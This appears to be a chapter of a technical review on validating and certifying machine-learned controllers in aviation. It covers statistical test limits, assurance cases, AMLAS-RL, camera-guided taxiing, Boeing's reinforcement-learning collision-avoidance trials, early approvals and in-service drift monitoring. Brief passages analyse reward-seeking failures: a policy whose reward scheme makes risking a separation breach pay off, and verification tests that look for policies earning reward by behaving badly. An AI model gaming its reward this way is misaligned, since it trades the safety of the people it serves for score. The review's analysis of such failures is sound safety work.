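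Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that decides if each run passed were reliable. If that program has a one in 100 chance of overlooking the failures that matter, a billion hours of testing with no detected failures can't justify more than about 99% confidence.

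They also suggest that society could accept less strict requirements for some systems early in their service. They would make this an open political decision about acceptable risk, which seems better than claiming a rate that nobody has shown.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a small failure rate. The tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each run a weight to correct for this:

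estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of failed runs) / (number of runs)

weight = (probability of the conditions in service) / (probability of the conditions in the test)

Suppose low sun shines into the camera on one taxi in 10,000, and the aircraft fails on one in ten of those taxis. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁵. Ordinary random simulation would take about 10 million runs to produce 100 failures. If the tester puts low sun in half of 2,000 runs, about 100 of them fail. Each failed run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁵, which matches the true rate.

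The estimate can give false confidence, although the saving is real. The other 1,000 runs, without low sun, have a weight of about 2 each, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate a hundredfold. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in ordinary light is below about 0.3%, a limit 300 times the estimated total rate. The small figure is credible only if the tester has a separate reason to believe that nearly all failures happen in low sun. A search for failures can suggest which conditions to emphasise, but it may miss some.

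The weights also have to match the conditions where the controller will be used. At an airport where low sun affects one taxi in 1,000, the failure rate would be ten times higher. If someone notices the difference, the tester can correct for it by changing the weights, without running new simulations. Changing the weights can't correct for errors in how the simulator renders the sun, however.

### Error bounds from held-out taxis

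Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a bound on the next error, whatever the shape of the error distribution. For taxiing, it could work like this:

1. Set aside 99 recorded taxis that played no part in training.
2. For each one, find the network's largest average position error over any three seconds.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 m.

The next taxi's value then has at least a 95% chance of being 0.8 m or less. This is because, if all 100 taxis take place under the same conditions, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

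The method requires the taxi runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities do not depend on their order. A new airport, a different season or a scratched lens can break this condition. It can also fail if a pilot steered during the recorded runs and the network steers in later ones.

The 95% is also an average over all taxis. If one taxi in ten takes place at dawn, the bound could hold on 99% of the other taxis and only 59% of those at dawn. Calculating a separate bound for dawn would fix this, but would need enough dawn recordings. Very small error probabilities also require a lot of data, since a bound that fails on at most one taxi in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 held-out taxis.

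### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems by statistical testing, without looking inside the network. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input changes ε that the system must tolerate. Testers then estimate an upper bound on the failure probability, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

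The testing method starts with a correctly classified image and applies many small random changes to it. For each changed image, testers record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, testers fit a curve to them and use it to estimate how often the network would misclassify the image. They average the results over many images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the same kind of bound that gave the test-set sizes in earlier sections.

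Separating the two stages stops a developer from choosing the target after seeing the results, and makes clear that society should decide how much risk is acceptable.

The statistics are less convincing at the rates aviation needs. Levy and Perl use δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence as their example and say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size, but they don't work it out. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ it is

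n = ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. A direct test would need 4.6 billion independent images with no failures, which is 500 million times fewer images.

The assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 values usually extends just beyond three. Testing the fit therefore provides almost no evidence about the far tail, which determines the estimate. If one change in 100,000 makes the network fail abruptly, 1,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow vulnerability and falsely certify an unsafe system.

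The method also leaves out images that the network gets wrong even before they are changed. Boeing's network put 38% of its test images in the wrong position band, so a certificate based on the rest would not cover the network's main problem. The example also sets δ per hour, while the method estimates a probability per changed image. Converting one into the other requires knowing how long errors last.

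Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a car's emergency braking camera. They divide the allowed risk among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They report no measurements from a braking system and call for a full trial on a real system. As it stands, the proposal is more useful for setting and checking modest targets than for showing that the risk is as low as 10⁻⁹.

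### Old evidence and a new network

Test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. Suppose a taxiing network fails on its 200th flight, the developer retrains it, and the new version completes 100 clean flights. The upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 3%, based on its own 100 flights, rather than the 1% that 300 clean flights would give. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so only a long clean run afterwards can restore confidence.

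Repeatedly restarting the count makes it more likely that a developer will get a clean record by chance. A network that fails on 1% of flights has a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If a developer tries ten such networks, restarting the count for each one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a clean record. A reviewer should therefore ask to see every series of tests, including the abandoned ones.

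Not all the earlier work is lost:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and safety requirement | Still valid if the use is unchanged |
| Held-out test images | Still usable, except those that influenced the retraining |
| Test results and proofs about the network | Repeat them |
| Conformal error bound | Recalculate it from held-out taxis |
| Clean flights | Start a new count |
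| Tests of the monitor and backup | Still valid for those parts, but measure the takeover rate again |

The developer can also save some effort by replaying recorded flights through the old and new networks. If their estimates never differ by more than a few centimetres, the new network would probably have steered those flights in much the same way. This works for a small update, but not for retraining meant to change the network's behaviour.

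### What goes into an assurance case

No single piece of evidence covers the whole safety claim, so developers need a way to show how the pieces fit together. An assurance case contains claims, the evidence for them, the argument that connects the two, and the assumptions behind that argument. Here is one small part of a case for taxiing:

- **Claim:** at a heading error of up to 5°, the backup stops the aircraft before its wheels leave the pavement.
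- **Argument:** the aircraft drifts at most 1.3 m while stopping, and the monitor acts while at least 1.3 m remains.
- **Evidence:** measurements of braking distance, delay and position error.
- **Assumption:** the brakes slow the aircraft by at least 1 m/s².

Writing down the assumption lets a reviewer see that wet pavement could defeat the claim. Specialists call such reasons for doubt defeaters, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts them into types.

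Assurance cases have helped new kinds of aviation system gain acceptance before detailed rules existed. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that NASA researchers considered them the most suitable way to set out the argument for increasingly autonomous aircraft. It also notes that EASA's machine-learning guidance at the time did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

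A developer can complete every part of the format and still have a weak argument, such as one that relies on 300 flights from one sunny week.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

Hawkins and co-workers published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 as a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument. The original method covers supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies trained by reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL.

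| Stage | Main product | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the component | None |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test for | They cover sequences of actions, not single outputs |
| Data management | Data requirements and datasets | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the datasets |
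| Model learning | Trained model and development log | The log records the reward function |
| Model verification | Results from an independent team | Tests look for policies that earn reward by behaving badly |
| Model deployment | Integration tests and a log of errors | The log records the states that led up to each error |

The developers don't see the verification plan while they work, so they can't train the policy to pass it. If the policy fails a requirement, the team goes back to an earlier stage. AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given, so the hazard assessment needs its own argument.

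Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle, not an aircraft. The vehicle had to reach a goal before running out of energy, avoid an obstacle, and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that might damage its cargo. The independent team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 from positions close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from another 5,000 trials.

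| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps in any mission | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The researchers concluded that the policy generally met its requirements but failed two of them near the obstacle, and they advised returning to the data management stage. The targeted tests were worthwhile because the policy would have passed if only the random tests had been used.

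A strict reviewer would have stopped it sooner, because the evidence leaves two requirements unproven. With 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of reaching the goal runs from about 56% to 65%, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The time limit applies to every mission, but the table gives only averages, and many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even though the average was 15.5. The probability model doesn't settle either point, because its numbers come from the same simulator and policy.

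The model's printed formulas also appear to swap two outcomes. As written, they require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions and reach its goal on at most 10%. This is probably a labelling mistake, since the reported results make sense, but it shows why a proof or calculation needs checking against a plain-language statement of the requirement.

The example also avoids the sim-to-real gap. Imrie and colleagues say the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is possible only because both are simulated. They plan a larger trial with a physical robot. An aircraft developer would also need evidence that the simulator is accurate enough.

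### A running measure for taxiing

An ordinary assurance case is fixed before the aircraft enters service. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, developed a number that a computer can update during a taxi:

P(|true cross-track error| < 2 m)

Professional pilots helped set the 2 m limit. The unmanned aircraft was arranged like TaxiNet, but its perception network had about 100 layers. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) covered only the learned component, and the later paper extends the method to the whole system.

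The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities change from one moment to the next. It divides the runway's width into nine bands, seven of them within 2 m of the centreline. At each step it combines:

- the probability of each band a moment earlier
- the perception network's previous estimates, which affected the steering
- a second reading of the camera image by 280 decision trees
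- a check for images unlike the training data

The measure is the total probability of the seven inner bands. The model can also predict a few steps ahead, which could warn the aircraft before it strays. The model is based on simulated taxiing in clear and overcast weather between 7.30 am and 2 pm.

Anyone choosing an alarm threshold would need to know what the model outputs when observations differ from its data. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to spread its probability evenly in that case. If that means equal shares for the nine bands, the model would output 7/9, or 78%, which looks fairly reassuring even though the model has no information about which band is correct. An alarm set to sound below 70% would never be triggered by this even spread.

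The estimated probability that the aircraft is within 2 m applies to a single moment, but the safety claim covers the whole taxi. If the estimate is 99.9% for each second of a ten-minute taxi, the chance of staying within 2 m throughout is about 55% if the seconds are independent and 99.9% if they all succeed or fail together. Before relying on the estimate, testers should check it against the aircraft's actual position. For example, the aircraft should have been within 2 m in about 95% of the moments when the estimate was 95%. The decision trees were trained on the same simulated conditions as the perception network and receive the same images, so both could produce wrong outputs with high confidence at the same time.

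A *dynamic assurance case* would combine such a measure with the written argument. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that people should revise the argument between missions, while the aircraft uses the measure to decide when to intervene. They left the updating to future work. Software could help maintain the written argument by tracking which claims depend on which evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) presents a tool for maintaining a case when the system or its requirements change. AMLAS describes no automated support for this task.

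### A case for a taxiing aircraft

Suppose a developer wants approval for camera-guided taxiing at 5 m/s, in daylight, at one airport. The safety assessment classes leaving the pavement as a major failure, so the top claim is that it happens on fewer than one flight in 100,000. A network, a position monitor and an automatic brake share the work. The case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
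|---|---|---|
| The network needs a takeover on at most one flight in 100 | 300 test flights without a takeover, and a failure search in simulation | The test flights represent normal service |
| A takeover fails at most once in 1,000 | 3,000 successful test takeovers, and conventional assurance of the software | The tests cover the conditions that cause takeovers |
| The monitor knows the aircraft's position | Satellite receiver tests and a surveyed map | Satellite errors stay within the stated margin |
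| The aircraft taxis only in the stated conditions | Clock, weather reports and a map of permitted taxiways | The written conditions include everything that matters |
| The evidence applies to the installed network | Records of the weights, and tests on the aircraft's computer | Nobody has changed the network since |

The first two figures multiply to exactly one in 100,000, so the case has no margin. Each is a 95% bound, and the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. Every other assumption can only add risk. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to count this risk, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. If satellite errors exceed their margin on one flight in 100,000, that alone uses up the allowance. The developer would have to show that such errors are rarer, or that most of them do no harm.

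The claim about takeovers is probably the weakest. A reviewer would ask how many of the 3,000 tests took place on wet pavement. If 30 did, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for wet pavement is nearly 10%. If rain also causes the takeovers, the evidence is consistent with almost one accident in 1,000 flights, about 100 times the limit. The developer could respond by testing 3,000 takeovers on wet pavement or by prohibiting taxiing in rain.

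The 300 flights can be challenged on similar grounds. If they took place on ten days, with the same light and surface throughout each day, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%. The reviewer would want to see the dates, taxiways and weather, and any earlier series that ended in a failure.

A careful reviewer would also ask how the testers measured the aircraft's true position. If they used the same satellite receiver as the monitor, an error in the receiver could make a bad flight look good and keep the monitor from detecting the problem. An independent survey instrument would remove this doubt during testing, but in service the monitor would still need another source of position data. The Collins Aerospace design that Cofer describes has separate monitors based on inertial sensors, satellite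 positioning and conventional image processing, and can slow the aircraft as well as stop it.

The list of operating conditions is harder to test with numbers, because the danger comes from conditions nobody listed. The reviewer could walk the permitted taxiways, look for painted strips, crossings and worn markings, and ask for the network's results at each one. Boeing's network would have failed this check at the runway intersection.

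If the developer can't answer one of these attacks, the regulator could still approve the controller with restrictions. It could limit use to dry taxiways, lower the speed so that the backup has more room, or require a pilot who can take over. Each restriction needs its own evidence.

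## Trials on full-size aircraft, first approvals and monitoring in service

Developers usually introduce a learned function on full-size aircraft through a series of restricted permissions, each allowing it to do a little more than the last. Under such permissions, learned functions have taxied aircraft, planned routes and flown a fighter, all with pilots aboard. Approval for ordinary service has come more slowly, and the leading civil candidate only alerts the crew.

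### From recording to limited authority

The FAA recommends gaining experience first where society accepts more risk, such as with experimental aircraft and small drones. An experimental permission allows test flying without the evidence that passenger service would need, so holding one is little evidence that the learned function is safe.

A camera-guided taxiing system might then go through these steps:

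| Step | What the network does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Estimates position while a pilot steers | Errors against a surveyed position, including runs where the pilot taxies off-centre on purpose |
| Supervised steering | Steers slowly on a closed runway | Planted faults that the pilot catches in time, and a log of every intervention |
| Wider limits | Steers in one new condition at a time, such as a higher speed or a wet surface | Enough runs in the new condition to compare with the old ones |
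| Limited authority in service | Steers in stated conditions, with a cap on its commands | A complete assurance case, with the monitor and backup tested as installed |

As in quadrotor tests, changing one condition at a time makes a failure easier to explain.

A safety pilot protects the aircraft only if the worst fault leaves time to act. Suppose the network turns the nosewheel as far as the system allows and holds it there. The pilot reacts after three seconds, straightens the wheel and brakes at 3 m/s². Starting on the centreline, the aircraft ends up this far away:

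| Taxi speed | Cap on steering | Distance from the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 10° | 1.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 6.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 10° | Over 14 m before braking starts |
| 10 m/s | 2° | 6.6 m |

On the 20 m runway from earlier sections, the outer wheel leaves the pavement when the aircraft is 8.2 m from the centreline. The pilot can therefore catch this fault at 5 m/s but not at 10 m/s, unless the system caps the steering at about 2°. The cap has little effect near the centreline, because when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's steering law commands 2° only at 2.7 m out. Further out, the cap slows the recovery.

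### Boeing's collision-avoidance policy

In 2021 Boeing used a Cessna 208 Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, to demonstrate a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how the policy guides the aircraft around another and back to its route.

The aircraft's existing controller flies a path planned using the policy, so the policy doesn't move the control surfaces itself. For each plan request, the software runs the policy and a simplified model of the aircraft forward together to produce a path of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. This takes less than 60 milliseconds. The researchers had found that connecting the policy directly to the controller was unreliable and caused oscillations. Planning a whole path also lets engineers or a monitor inspect it before the aircraft follows it.

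The aircraft model used in training was deliberately less agile than the real Caravan. It could turn at no more than 3° per second, while the Caravan can turn at 5° per second. At 100 m/s, the model's tightest turn has a radius of 1.9 km and the Caravan's has a radius of 1.1 km, so the Caravan has turning ability to spare when it follows a planned turn.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably unavoidable. For example, if they fly head-on at 60 m/s each and start less than about 3 km apart, even an immediate turn at 3° per second can't keep them 1 km apart, the separation used in training. A safety requirement for this function would therefore need to specify a minimum distance at which avoidance must start.

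The reward may explain some of the other failures. A training run earned 100 points for returning to the route without breaking the separation, −10 for keeping the separation but missing the route, and −100 for breaking it. If trying to return breaks the separation with probability q, the expected reward, ignoring discounting, is

100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q

This is better than −10 whenever q is below 0.55, so the policy could score higher by trying to return with a 50% chance of breaking the separation than by staying safely away.

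Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the policy fails too often to work alone and needs a monitor. They assumed a single other aircraft that flies straight and whose position and speed the system knows perfectly. They leave the flight data to a separate publication, so their paper doesn't include the number of airborne encounters or the closest distance. The 98% figure comes from simulation, and the flight demonstration mainly showed that the system's components work together on a real aircraft.

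Engineers later used Marabou, the tool from the taxiing stress tests, to analyse a smaller policy network from the same line of work, which had already flown in a controlled experiment with two aircraft. They picked six encounters in which the right response was fairly obvious, such as turning away from an aircraft coming head-on. In five of the six, the network could give a command contrary to their expectations. In another test, changing the scaled inputs by 0.02 switched the command from a strong left turn to a right turn. The engineers blamed training that rarely reached the critical situations. They analysed only single commands and did not include any monitor that might have rejected a bad plan.

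### Camera-guided taxiing, take-off and landing

Boeing (2025) reported that a Caravan had taxied back and forth on a runway at a NASA site in California earlier that year, with the pilots "largely hands off the controls". Boeing didn't specify there which parts were learned. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes what appears to be the same system, and writes that it is based on machine learning and is part of a joint project with EASA. According to Boeing, the learned part in that project handles perception, and a separate subsystem controls steering, thrust and brakes while pilots supervise. This is the same division of work as in TaxiNet.

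The trial tested only part of the intended system. EASA's guidance describes an auto-taxi system that receives clearance from ground control by ordinary radio, as Inside Unmanned Systems reports. In California, engineers in a trailer transcribed the instructions and sent them to the aircraft digitally, and people on board accepted them. The trial therefore provides no evidence about misheard clearances, which could send an aircraft onto the wrong runway even if it tracks the centreline perfectly.

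Boeing did not report tracking errors, the number of runs or how many times pilots intervened, and was still analysing the data when it announced the tests. It described the tests as a first step towards trials at a more realistic airport, and said tests on a commercial jet might follow.

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) mentions an Airbus project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. When the project ended in 2020, Airbus reported making more than 500 flights with a large jet, the A350, using image recognition to guide the aircraft. About 450 of those flights only collected video for developing the algorithms. Six flights, with five take-offs and landings each, tested the automated functions with a crew aboard. Even if all 30 landings succeeded without help, they would show with 95% confidence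 only that the failure rate is below about one in ten.

### Learned agents in a fighter

Military programmes have given trained policies more authority. In the AlphaDogfight trials, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs fought each other and a human pilot, but only in simulation (Boeing slides, 2024).

In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force began test flights with learned agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights and manoeuvred at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could take back control, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

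These flights are stronger evidence than simulation that a trained policy can fly an agile aircraft, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even 21 flights without an intervention would be consistent with an intervention rate as high as 13%. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

### Automated flights that may involve no learned control

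Conventional software can fly an aircraft autonomously, although companies and the press often describe such aircraft as examples of AI. AFRL's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* describes a Cessna 208B that flew between Hawaiian islands while people operated it from Guam. The safety pilot aboard did not have to touch the controls. The system logged 43 hours over six flights, according to NextGen Defense. If no pilot intervened during those hours, the developer could be 95% confident that interventions are needed less often than about once every 14 hours.

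*AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration* (Clouse, 2024) reports a similar mission in California, in which another Cessna 208B could taxi, take off, avoid obstacles and land without human input. Neither account says that the aircraft used a learned controller. The flights gave useful experience of remote operation and of working with a safety pilot, but a developer can't cite them as evidence that a learned controller is safe.

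The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is harder to classify. The FAA says machine learning produced its weighted risk models, but the related ACAS Xu stores its decisions in a table that engineers can inspect entry by entry, unlike the weights of a neural network. AIN (2026) reported that Reliable Robotics staged encounters between an automated Caravan and other aircraft around Hollister airport in California. The tests confirmed that ACAS X behaves differently near an airport than en route, so a developer who tests only en route would have little evidence about its behavior in the airport traffic pattern.

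### The first approvals

No learned controller appears to have civil certification as of October 2026. The closest candidate is PilotEye, a system from the Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne. Its neural network detects other aircraft in camera images to help the pilot see them, but it cannot steer the aircraft.

Daedalean applied for approval at assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure could have major effects. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four planned audits, according to AIN (2025). The company also has a helicopter version, and each regulator reviews the other's work on the two products.

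The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and AIN later gave the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. It is unclear whether that happened. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation, and Ryan's September 2026 account of EASA's AI programme mentions no certified system.

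Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri in 2025 that the company had developed a certification method with both regulators. This may well be true for a level C detector that leaves every decision to the pilot, but it doesn't establish a method for a network that steers the aircraft. AIN (2024) reported that Eclipse Aerospace had begun testing Daedalean's traffic detection on an Eclipse 550 jet. The system is eventually meant to also offer landing guidance and navigation without GPS, but in 2024 the project was not yet on a path to certification.

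Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that runway-overrun alerting might be EASA's first AI approval, ahead of traffic detection. EASA approved such a system, which only warns the crew, for Embraer's E2 airliner in 2026. But AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) says only that it uses "predictive algorithms", which could be ordinary equations for speed and braking distance. Without further evidence, the approval doesn't count as a first for machine learning.

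An alerting system can make flying less safe if pilots rely on it too much. Suppose a pilot spots 60% of nearby aircraft without help and a detector independently finds 90%. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. If the pilot starts looking outside less and spots only 20%, they miss 8%, still far less than the 40% an attentive pilot would miss alone. But if low sun also cuts the detector's rate to 30%, they miss 56%, which is worse than having no detector and an attentive pilot. Regulators therefore need to know how pilots behave after months of using the system, which a short flight test can't show.

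### Watching a frozen network in service

The FAA treats in-service monitoring of learned systems as part of the continued operational safety programme, the existing process for finding and correcting problems in approved aircraft. CAPA reports that EASA also plans continuous safety assessment for the traffic detector.

The conditions in which a frozen network operates can change over time, which is called drift. An airport may repaint its markings or install brighter lights, and a camera lens may slowly become scratched. The FAA expects developers to consider, before approval, the conditions an aircraft will meet over its whole service life, and to deal with later departures from them through the same safety programme.

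Some departures from the operational design domain, such as taxiing at night or on an unapproved taxiway, are easy to detect with a clock or a map. Neither would show new paint on an approved taxiway, so after each taxi the operator could compare the network's estimates with an independent position record and flag every stretch where they differ by more than, say, 1 m for three seconds. This would catch the lasting errors that are dangerous for TaxiNet, including those that caused no incident because the pilot or the backup took over.

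How quickly an operator notices drift depends on how much the fleet flies. Suppose takeovers from the network normally occur on one flight in 100, and drift raises this to three in 100. The expected number of takeovers in 500 flights then rises from 5 to 15. An alarm that goes off at 11 takeovers would detect this change about 88% of the time, and without drift would go off by chance in about 1% of 500-flight periods. A fleet making 50 flights a day would complete 500 flights in ten days, while a single aircraft making four a day would need about four months.

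Fleet averages can hide a local problem. If an airport with 2% of the flights repaints its taxiways and the takeover rate there jumps from 1% to 30%, the fleet-wide rate rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. Operators should compare airports, times of day and individual aircraft as well as tracking the total.

Missed detections are harder to monitor, because a traffic detector produces no record of an aircraft it missed. An operator can compare the detector's output with the positions that many aircraft broadcast by radio, but this leaves out aircraft that don't broadcast, and a camera is most useful for detecting those. To estimate the miss rate for these aircraft, the operator could have people check a random sample of recorded images.

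Incident reports can also miss errors, because a network can give a wrong estimate without triggering a fault message. Developers therefore need their own list of reportable events, such as takeovers, long disagreements with another sensor and operation outside the approved conditions. Each report should include the original images and the exact version of the network, so that engineers can replay the event. If the aircraft stores only the network's estimates, engineers can identify an error but not its cause.

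### Which changes need fresh approval

Developers may use data from service to retrain a learned system, but the FAA says that each new version must go through safety assurance. It doesn't list which changes are small enough to need less evidence, and leaves future assurance methods to set out proportionate ways to assess a revision. A reasonable division for a taxiing system might be:

| Change | Likely treatment |
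|---|---|
| New weights | New version of the network, with new tests and a new takeover rate |
| Same weights on a different processor | Show that the outputs match within the stated tolerance |
| Different camera or windscreen | Collect new images and repeat the performance tests, even if the weights stay the same |
| Permission to taxi at night | New operating conditions, with evidence for the network, monitor and backup |
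| Repainted taxiway | No change to the aircraft, but a check that the network still works there |

Assurance also limits how often a developer can release updates. If each version needs 300 supervised flights to show that takeovers are rare enough, monthly updates would require about ten test flights a day. Combining several improvements in one release reduces the testing but leaves known faults in service for longer. In the meantime, the operator can restrict the conditions of use, for example by removing a taxiway where the controller performs poorly from the approved map.

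The FAA regards systems that keep learning in service as a research topic and says they might need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification.

Software updates can also cause accidents that have not been attributed to a learned component. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed in rain during tests in Oregon. According to documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board, a software update had made their laser height sensors more prone to false readings in rain. The drones' software registered a landing while they were still in the air and stopped the motors.

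A retrained perception network could fail in the same way, by handling ordinary conditions better but rain worse. Replaying recorded flights through the old and new versions could reveal this before release, provided the recordings cover every approved weather condition. Developers should also check how the rest of the system responds to a wrong output. In the Amazon accidents, requiring a second, independent sign of ground contact before shutdown could have kept the motors running despite the false height reading.
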